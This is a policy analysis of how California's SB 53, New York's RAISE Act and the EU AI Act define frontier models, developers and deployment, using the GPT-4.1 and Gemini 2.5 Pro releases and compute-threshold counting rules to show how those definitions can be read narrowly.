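# Statutory definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and deployment, and how well they resist narrowing

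## The three laws and the voluntary commitments that came before them

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The main examples are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and the part of the European Union's AI Act that deals with general-purpose models. A company covered by one of these laws must assess whether its models could contribute to severe harm, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack, and report serious incidents to a public authority. Leading developers had promised much of this in 2023 and 2024, but no regulator could enforce those pledges.

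Duties of this kind apply only when a model, a company or an act meets a condition in a statutory definition, called a trigger. In California, for instance, a "frontier developer" must issue a transparency report when it "deploys" a new "frontier model", and the statute defines all three terms. If the model falls just short of the definition, or the release doesn't count as deployment, the company does not have to issue a report, however strict the rules on what a report must contain.

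Narrowing means reading a term so that fewer models, companies or acts fall under a duty, while the text stays the same. It need not be dishonest, because every definition has doubtful cases and a company's lawyers can usually find a respectable argument for the reading that burdens their client less. But unlike a legislative amendment, a narrow reading needs no vote, and outsiders may learn of it only when a document they expected doesn't appear. This happened twice in the spring of 2025, under the voluntary commitments.

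### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models to find dangerous behavior, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and to publish reports on what each model can do, where it fails and how it performed in safety evaluations. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

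Under a scope clause, the voluntary commitments that mentioned particular models covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Within days, Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments left out every model no more capable than GPT-4.

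The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover more releases every year, because almost every serious new model beats GPT-4. If it means the day of release, a company that releases its second-best model has no obligations for it. The text also gives no measure for "overall", and a model can lead in programming but trail in science. The companies promised red-teaming for "major" public releases and reports for "significant" ones, but the text defines neither adjective and sets no deadline for the reports.

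Sixteen companies, including Google and OpenAI, signed a second set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks and to assess those risks before deploying a model. Each also promised to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them.

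This time the text defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This is wider than the White House clause because it includes models that only equal the most advanced ones. The definition is still a comparison, and it gives no date for the comparison and no way to measure capabilities. The text left the thresholds to the signatories, with input from governments "as appropriate". Signatories could also withhold information if they judged that releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The document uses the verb "deploy" throughout but does not define it.

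### Two disputed releases in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025 without a system card (Google calls it a "model card"), the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model and what it found. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that OpenAI justified the omission by saying GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks.

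This was true as a statement about benchmarks. A comparison table in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) shows GPT-4.1 well behind o3: 5.4 percent against 20.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines, and 66.3 against 83.3 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The scores for repairing real software faults were 54.6 and 69.1. OpenAI did document its strongest models, releasing o3 and o4-mini two days after GPT-4.1 and publishing a system card for the pair the same day (OpenAI, 2025).

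The argument leaves out GPT-4o, the older model that GPT-4.1 improved on. OpenAI's safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found certain risks, though below the level at which the company would have held the model back. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so it could have passed that level despite being weaker than o3. Kahn and Nolan noted that nobody outside the company could know whether it had, since OpenAI did not plan to publish a technical report. On the wording, though, OpenAI had a decent case. GPT-4.1 falls outside the White House clause if "current" means the day of release, but inside it if "current" means July 2023. It falls outside the Seoul definition if benchmarks decide which models are the most advanced. Neither text gave anyone the authority to choose between these readings.

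Google could not have used the same reason for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It announced the model on March 25, 2025, saying it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and Nolan and Kahn (2025) judged in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the White House commitments almost certainly covered it. Google released no model card with it, and on April 2 a spokesperson told them that testing had taken place before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A day later Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, gave the news site TechCrunch a fuller explanation. According to TIME's account that August, she said the release was "experimental" and that Google meant to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback, improve it, and publish a model card when the production version launched.

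The release was not very limited. At first, only paying subscribers had the model in the Gemini app. Four days after the announcement, Google opened it to every free user (9to5Google, *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp) to free users*). TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions. Google then began selling developers access to a "public preview" while the experimental version stayed free (Google, *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

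Google published a short model card, with only a brief section on safety tests, 22 days after the release. It added detailed evaluation results on April 28 and a technical report on the whole Gemini 2.5 family in late June. Google had decided to issue such reports once per model family, after general availability. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw another gap in that policy, because specialized versions, such as one tuned for cybersecurity, might never get their own safety results, even though tuning can change a model's behavior markedly.

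The delayed results included a cybersecurity alert. Google tests its models against "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards, and sets alert thresholds well below them. In the May version of its model card, Google reported that the experimental model from March had reached the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level, though not the level itself, and that the company would test more often as a result. By the time Google published its detailed evaluations, the public had been using the model for over a month.

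In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that they asked the company to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had tested Gemini 2.5. Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the March 25 release.

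The letter's signatories had a strong case that Google had deployed the model, since a model open to anyone with a Google account has been deployed in any ordinary sense of the term. The text of the commitments gave them a weaker case that Google had broken its word. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risk before deployment, which Google said it had done, and to report publicly, which it eventually did. The Seoul text sets a deadline for the safety frameworks, which were due by the next AI summit, in France, but neither set of commitments sets one for reports on individual models. Google's conduct was also less exceptional than the letter might suggest. OpenAI had published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late that same winter, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July.

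OpenAI had narrowed the range of models covered by the voluntary commitments, and Google had narrowed the range of acts. The three laws define which models and acts they cover. They also define which companies must comply, whereas the voluntary commitments applied to the companies that signed them.

### Counting computation

In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature explained its move to binding rules by saying that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them were reporting in a way that was "consistent and sufficient". The statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model by the number of computing operations used to train it, not by comparison with other companies' models. New York's law uses the same count, and the EU's rules use such a count as a starting point.

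The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or one addition, on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. To see where the total comes from, take a language model with a certain number of weights. Training means running through an enormous body of text in small pieces called tokens, predicting each next piece, and adjusting the weights to make the prediction better. Each weight takes part in roughly two operations per token to produce the prediction and about four more to work out the correction. For a model of the standard kind, a rule of thumb follows:

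training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, a 6 followed by 24 zeros. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26, and the EU presumes a model to be in its top class above 10^25. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need just under four months.

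The laws' thresholds count total floating-point operations, so a slow computer can reach them if it runs for long enough. This total is commonly confused with floating-point operations per second, which measures a chip's speed and is also abbreviated "FLOPS". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, spells out the term as the per-second measure when it describes the thresholds.

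A computation threshold appeals to lawmakers because developers budget computation before training starts, so they can tell early whether the law will apply. It also rules out the argument OpenAI made about GPT-4.1, because having a stronger model elsewhere in the company doesn't change the amount of computation used to train this one. But computation is an input that is only loosely related to dangerous capability, and a developer may not disclose its total.

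### The three laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. It has been in force since January 1, 2026. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, which closes the timing gap that Google's release had exposed. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in each transparency report, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models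 internally. The act also protects certain employees who report dangers. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* contrasts this with SB 1047, under which the penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of computing costs.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, then signed an amended version on March 27, 2026 that brought its main definitions into line with California's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Wiley Rein sets out the final text in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports closely follow California's, but a frontier developer has only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining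 that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can also write regulations. Large frontier developers must file a statement with that office identifying themselves and, if privately held, their principal owners. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that fails to file its statement or to correct false information in it.

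The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, before either state had a law of this kind. Most of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and has applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, could enforce it only from August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). All providers of these models must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. CSIS lists four more duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the top class: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating its risks, reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity. The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail for companies that sign it. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent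 of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The penalties differ enough to affect how hard a company will look for a narrow reading of the law. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it can apply to. The European maximum for a provider with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, or 3%. A company may still care more about the duty than the fine, because publishing a framework commits it publicly and critics can quote its risk summary.

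### Four tests for a definition

How well a definition holds up depends partly on whether outsiders can check that a model, company or release meets it. They can easily check revenue in audited accounts, but not a training total that only the developer's engineers have seen. California's legislature addressed this by telling the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with an aim toward ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Being able to check the facts doesn't settle every dispute, though. In March 2025, everyone could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to the public, but there was still an argument about what to call that release.

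It therefore matters whether the company or an authority decides doubtful cases. Under the voluntary commitments, each signatory judged its own conduct, and critics could only write letters. Under SB 53, the developer still makes the first judgment, since it files a report only after someone in the company concludes that one is due. But the Attorney General can take the matter to court, where judges must construe the act liberally to serve its purposes, which favors the wider reading where the words allow two. The EU goes further and lets the Commission place a model in the top class by its own decision, known as designation.

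Ways of avoiding a duty also differ in how much a company must give up. Google could call a release experimental and still offer it to the same people on the same day. Training a much smaller model to stay below a threshold may lose a company its place in the market, and few would accept that to avoid writing a report. Changes to contracts, the order of releases or the corporate structure fall between these extremes, and some are easy to make. The test of a definition is how little a company has to change what it actually does to escape the duty, compared with the burden of complying.

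The definition in the old pledges holds up rather well as the technology changes, because "the most advanced models" will describe the frontier in ten years as accurately as it did in 2024. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations can end up covering ordinary models once computation becomes cheap, or missing dangerous ones if developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computation. Lawmakers have mostly accepted that risk in exchange for a trigger that is easier to check and harder to dispute. California's legislature acknowledged the risk in its findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that additional legislation may be needed then.

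## Frontier model: the compute thresholds

California defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" that its developer trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Under the text in AGORA, a foundation model must be "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) has the same wording.

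A model that fails any one of the three conditions is outside both laws, however much computation went into it. There is no set measure of "broad", but text collected from across the web is broad on any reading. Outsiders can test whether a model is adaptable by adapting it. The design condition leaves the most room for narrowing because it depends on the developer's purpose, which the developer knows best and can describe as it likes in its product literature.

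If a company tunes a general model to find software flaws and sells it as a security tool, it has only a weak argument that it designed this version for one kind of output, because the model keeps its broad training and a customer could still adapt it to other work. There is a much stronger case that a model trained from scratch only on DNA sequences falls outside the definition, even if it could help someone design a pathogen. For now, this exclusion makes little difference. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation goes into AI models, looked for audio, biology and game-playing models above 10^25 operations and found none, so any such model would have fallen short of California's higher threshold anyway.

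President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, had already used the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" and the 10^26 threshold. The word "integer" closes a small gap, because without it a developer that trained a model using whole-number arithmetic could say it had performed hardly any floating-point operations. The EU's text mentions only floating-point operations.

### The EU's two numbers

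The EU's AI Act first tests whether a model is general-purpose, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that add an indicative compute threshold to this test. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model above the threshold is still excluded if it is too specialized, such as one for transcription, weather forecasting or playing games.

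The threshold of 10^23 is low. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with only one billion weights reaches it after about 17 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 models that were likely above it in May 2025. Crossing it triggers only the EU's basic duties.

The second number is used to decide who owes the safety duties. Under the second paragraph of AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the American figure. A provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

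The two approaches to generality could give different results for video generators. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 includes OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, though it marks all three as speculative. The Commission's guidelines mention text-to-video, so a provider in Europe would struggle to argue that such a model is outside the rules. In California, a developer could argue that a model that only outputs video was not "designed for generality of output". The answer may depend on whether "generality" refers to the form of the output or to the range of things it can depict, and the statute doesn't specify which.

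### GPT-4.1 under a fixed number

OpenAI said it released GPT-4.1 without a system card because its own reasoning models were better. That reason would be irrelevant under a fixed compute threshold, because a frontier model remains one after better models appear. Such a threshold also avoids the need to choose a date or benchmark for comparing models.

None of these rules applied when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, but they can be applied to it in hindsight. Epoch AI estimates that its training compute exceeded 10^25, though it gives no figure, because GPT-4.1 performed better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. If that is right, the EU's presumption would cover GPT-4.1. We don't know whether it would meet California's threshold, and it may well not. The same list puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 and GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, both below that threshold. Even under SB 53, OpenAI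 might therefore have been free to release GPT-4.1 without a report. It would have had a stronger legal argument than the one it gave in 2025, but outsiders could not have checked it.

A fixed compute threshold can also reverse the ranking that OpenAI relied on. o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, but Epoch AI thinks it was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP because it is small. If both estimates are right, the EU's presumption covers GPT-4.1 but not the stronger o4-mini, unless the count includes the compute that larger models used to prepare o4-mini's training.

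Epoch AI's estimates are fairly good when a developer has published the size of a model and of its training data, or when the hardware and the length of the training run are known. Otherwise the group often infers the total from benchmark scores. When it tested this method by hiding the known totals of several models and estimating them, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the figure for GPT-4.5 were off by that much, the true total could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, a range that includes California's threshold of 10^26. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, wrote that the few models thought to exceed 10^26 included a recent one from OpenAI, but no OpenAI model on Epoch AI's list has an estimate that high.

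### How many models are above the thresholds

That list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, from the original GPT-4 to a model from Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Epoch AI could not confidently rule out another 22. Only two models have estimates above 10^26. The estimate for xAI's Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26, is fairly precise. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI considers anything between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 plausible, so that model may not have reached California's threshold.

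How fast these numbers grow will determine how many models regulators have to supervise. The most detailed forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), starts from the total computation available for AI worldwide and assumes that it will grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times the weight on the lower one. The paper then assigns 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

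Kumar and Manning then divided this training budget among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, most of the computation had gone to the largest models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90 percent of the computation. They assumed that this pattern would hold and that the largest model would take between 5 and 50 percent of each year's training budget. They filled each size class with randomly drawn models until its share of the budget was used up, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

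| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning checked their simulation by running it for 2020 to 2023, and every historical count fell within its range. This is limited support, because they had fitted the simulation to data from those same years. The 2024 figure is a slightly better test, although they had set the size of that year's largest model to its known value. The simulation gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had counted 24.

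Later evidence is mixed. The 33 models that Epoch AI had found by mid-2025 are consistent with the forecast of about 45 by December. The forecast for 10^26 looks a little high for that year, since the list had only two candidates by midyear and Singer and Phillips-Robins still spoke of "only a few" in October. Developers had found a way to improve their models with less training computation. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that even the richest companies needed time to build larger data centers, and describes the result as a pause in growth rather than a halt.

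Growth seems to have resumed. In late November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. This would fit the forecast of zero to five models above 10^27 by the end of the year. But Sacks was arguing that a proposed threshold of 10^25 was far too low, and he gave a round figure rather than a count of models.

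In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast the number of models above 10^26 by projecting the cost of the largest training run and then sampling smaller models around it. Its median forecast was about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 median is close to Kumar and Manning's 24 for the end of 2026, but both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement adds little confidence. The database covers only "notable" models, so the counts are too low, especially once a threshold is far below the largest models. Epoch AI also counts a model and its later refinements as one, whereas California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version". But some models in the database may never go on sale in California or Europe.

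Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models in each year from 2025 to 2028, which a regulator could plan for. But a developer would have to know the size of a competitor's largest run to know its own duties, and competitors often keep that secret. The choice between a fixed and a moving threshold also depends on whether a model's danger comes from its capabilities alone. A model trained with 10^26 operations is no less capable after someone else trains a bigger one, though it may be less dangerous if society's defenses improve along with the frontier.

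### Compute as a proxy for risk

Researchers were divided over compute thresholds well before SB 53. In 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them as an inexpensive initial filter for finding models that warrant closer scrutiny. Sara Hooker argued that year that lawmakers should avoid them because compute is a poor proxy for risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reported a "clear lack of consensus" and described a third position, that a compute threshold may be workable if combined with measures more closely tied to risk.

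The expert group that Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 took a view close to this third position. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised against using training compute alone and thought it might work best as a first screen. SB 53, signed three months later, uses compute alone to decide whether a foundation model is a frontier model, with the line at 10^26 operations and no further assessment of models on either side. The act adds a revenue test for its heavier duties, but revenue measures what a company can afford and is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. The EU's approach is closer to what Heim and Koessler proposed, because its threshold only creates a presumption and the Commission has other ways to bring a model under the rules.

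Critics' first objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, efficiency has historically doubled about every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in less than four and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. Until 2024, most of a language model's training compute went into pre-training, the first run through a body of text, and only about a hundredth as much went into post-training, the later refinement. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, new post-training methods then let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance.

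These savings had already weakened the link between compute and capability when Newsom signed SB 53. Three days earlier, Epoch AI had written that most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and three times that is still well under 10^26. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth with more compute than that, but it did not clearly outperform other companies' best models. The governor's expert group had named eight examples of frontier models as of March 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Of the eight, only Grok-3 has an estimated training compute above California's threshold. The legislature was in effect setting a threshold for the next generation of models, and if Sacks's figure is about right, the leading models have since passed it.

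DeepSeek is the usual example of a company below the compute threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that SB 53 would not cover its latest models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found those models far more vulnerable than comparable American ones to jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety rules, and to hijacking, in which someone else takes over an AI agent with hidden instructions. These tests measured weak safeguards rather than dangerous abilities, but the public would still want a safety report on a capable model with weak safeguards. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build, but the final definition has only the compute threshold.

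A newer objection is that the thresholds do not count inference, the computation a model does when it is used. A developer can get better results without further training by letting a finished model reason at length before it answers, or by running many copies on the same problem. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to generate one token, so reasoning for a million tokens takes about 2 × 10^17. That is tiny next to a threshold of 10^26, but it may be enough to solve a problem that the model would fail at if it answered at once. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute-threshold regimes and found that none of them attaches a duty to inference, but it kept training compute as a "useful pre-screen". Its comparison suggests no simple replacement, and a limit on inference would be awkward to apply because customers often decide how long a model works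 on a task.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the alternative measures become known too late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that regulating particular capabilities would be more direct, but points out that developers often discover these only after training a model, or even after releasing it. Compute can be measured without that delay, so it is better suited to duties that apply during training. The threshold also leaves most companies unregulated, because few can afford a training run of this size, and the paper expected each of those few to carry out only one or two a year.

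This is a good argument for having a compute threshold, though it doesn't show that a model below the threshold is safe. It also assumes the total is hard to dispute, which is true only for someone who has seen the records. Bommasani and colleagues noted that companies operating large data centers might be able to verify a developer's figures. They also pointed to an earlier New York AI rule that left each company to decide whether it was covered, and warned that such rules can end in "widespread null compliance". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that regulators still relied on figures reported by the developers, and that none of the three jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to check them. Benchmark results are easier to contest, but an outsider with access to the model can reproduce them.

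### Errors in both directions

A fixed threshold misses some dangerous models and includes some harmless ones, and both errors grow over time. The Reason Foundation expects a static number to miss efficient new models while still covering older, inefficient ones. The second error already occurs in Europe, where the presumption covers a model trained with as much compute as the original GPT-4, from 2023.

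As long as the main duties are to publish and to report, a threshold that is somewhat too low does less harm than one that is somewhat too high. If the threshold is too low, the developer of a harmless model has to write a report that few people need. That is a small burden for a company that can pay for 10^26 operations, though it will weigh more on smaller companies as the price of computation falls. Sacks made this argument against the proposed 10^25 threshold, which he said would give better-funded laboratories an advantage. If the threshold is too high and misses a dangerous model, there may be no report, and the state may learn of the model only after something has gone wrong. With heavier duties, such as a license to train, a threshold that is too low could do more harm than one that is too high.

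Neither error depends on anyone reading the definition narrowly. OpenAI left GPT-4.1 out of its voluntary commitments by interpreting "frontier" to exclude it, and critics could dispute that interpretation. But if a developer learns to train an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations, that model falls outside the act's definition however liberally a court construes it, because the definition requires more than 10^26. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on an early version of the expert group's report, warned that "discrete, quantitative thresholds are particularly at risk of becoming obsolete". It recommended keeping the thresholds and updating them, as governments do in other fields.

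## What counts towards training compute

A fixed threshold, such as 10^26 operations, stops developers from arguing about what "frontier" means, but they still have to decide which operations to count, and they can argue about that. Updating the threshold doesn't solve this problem. A company that builds a large model also runs experiments, abandons some of them, uses other models to generate training data, and keeps refining the model after its release. A model can fall on either side of the threshold depending on how much of this work is counted.

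### The rule in California and New York

Under California's rule, as published on the legal website Counsel Stack, the total "shall include" the computation used in "the original training run". It also takes in later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other "material modifications" that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". The current text on the New York State Senate website is identical. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

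This closes a gap in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) described how a developer could have avoided the threshold by heavily fine-tuning a model just below it instead of training a bigger one from scratch. They suggested counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute, because at about that point it produced a statistically significant gain in performance. The states' rule has no minimum, so a developer gains nothing by splitting its fine-tuning into small rounds.

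A developer could still exclude a minor update by arguing that it isn't "material", though minor updates rarely use enough computation to matter. The scope of "the original training run" is less clear, because the rule doesn't mention computation used to prepare training data. The state could answer that "shall include" doesn't limit the total to the listed items.

### The rule in the EU

The AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111, an explanatory paragraph before the Act's articles, extends this to "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. Its examples include generating synthetic data, which is training material that a model produces.

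An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the details. Its general rule is that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The table compares the guidelines with the American rule.

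| Computation | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training the models that go into a merged model | Counts | Unclear |
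| Training a larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to score attempts in reinforcement learning | Excluded | Unclear |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Excluded | Not mentioned |

The Commission counts the computation used to produce discarded samples, but not the computation used in discarded experiments. If a provider has a model write 100 solutions and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. If it tries a new way of generating solutions and discards all the results, it counts none of that computation, because the experiment helped only through what the staff learned. The distinction is reasonable, but it gives a provider that keeps one percent of a very large batch a reason to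 describe most of the batch as a failed experiment.

Abandoned training runs fall outside the count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting only the final run because test runs add more to general knowledge than to any one model. The singular in the American phrase "the original training run" supports the same reading.

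Merging, which combines the weights of separately trained models, is a harder case. Suppose a developer merges two models that each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. The European total is 1.2 × 10^26. In California, the developer could argue that only one of the two training runs counts, because the rule refers to "a preceding foundation model", and that merging takes hardly any computation. I doubt a court would accept this, because the definition is based on the computing power used to train the model, and both runs contributed to its weights.

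The Commission's guidelines require providers to add up the compute used to train all the weights they reuse. Erben and colleagues wanted a more lenient rule for models that a developer assembles from several ready-made ones, which would count only the largest component. They conceded that a developer could then hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

### Estimating the total

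Developers rarely count operations one by one. For a standard language model they can use the earlier rule of thumb, C = 6ND for short, with N parameters (mostly weights) and D training tokens. For a model with 10^12 parameters and 1.67 × 10^13 tokens:

C = 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 1.002 × 10^26

This is barely above the American threshold, and with 1.66 × 10^13 tokens the result would be 9.96 × 10^25, which is below it. The formula is far too rough to make such a small difference meaningful.

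The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60 percent for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier results. Fifty thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent utilization, would perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. At 38 percent, they would perform 9.5 × 10^25 in the same time.

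Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. For a model near the American threshold, one method might give 8.5 × 10^25 and the other 1.19 × 10^26. The researchers recommended that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates' product), which is about 1.01 × 10^26 in this example. That would stop a provider from picking the lower estimate.

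The Commission lets providers use any method, as long as they document their assumptions and judge the estimate to be accurate within 30 percent. A provider could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25, above the level at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities. The American definitions prescribe no method or margin of error, so a developer with an estimate of 9 × 10^25 has to decide for itself how sure it needs to be that it is under the threshold.

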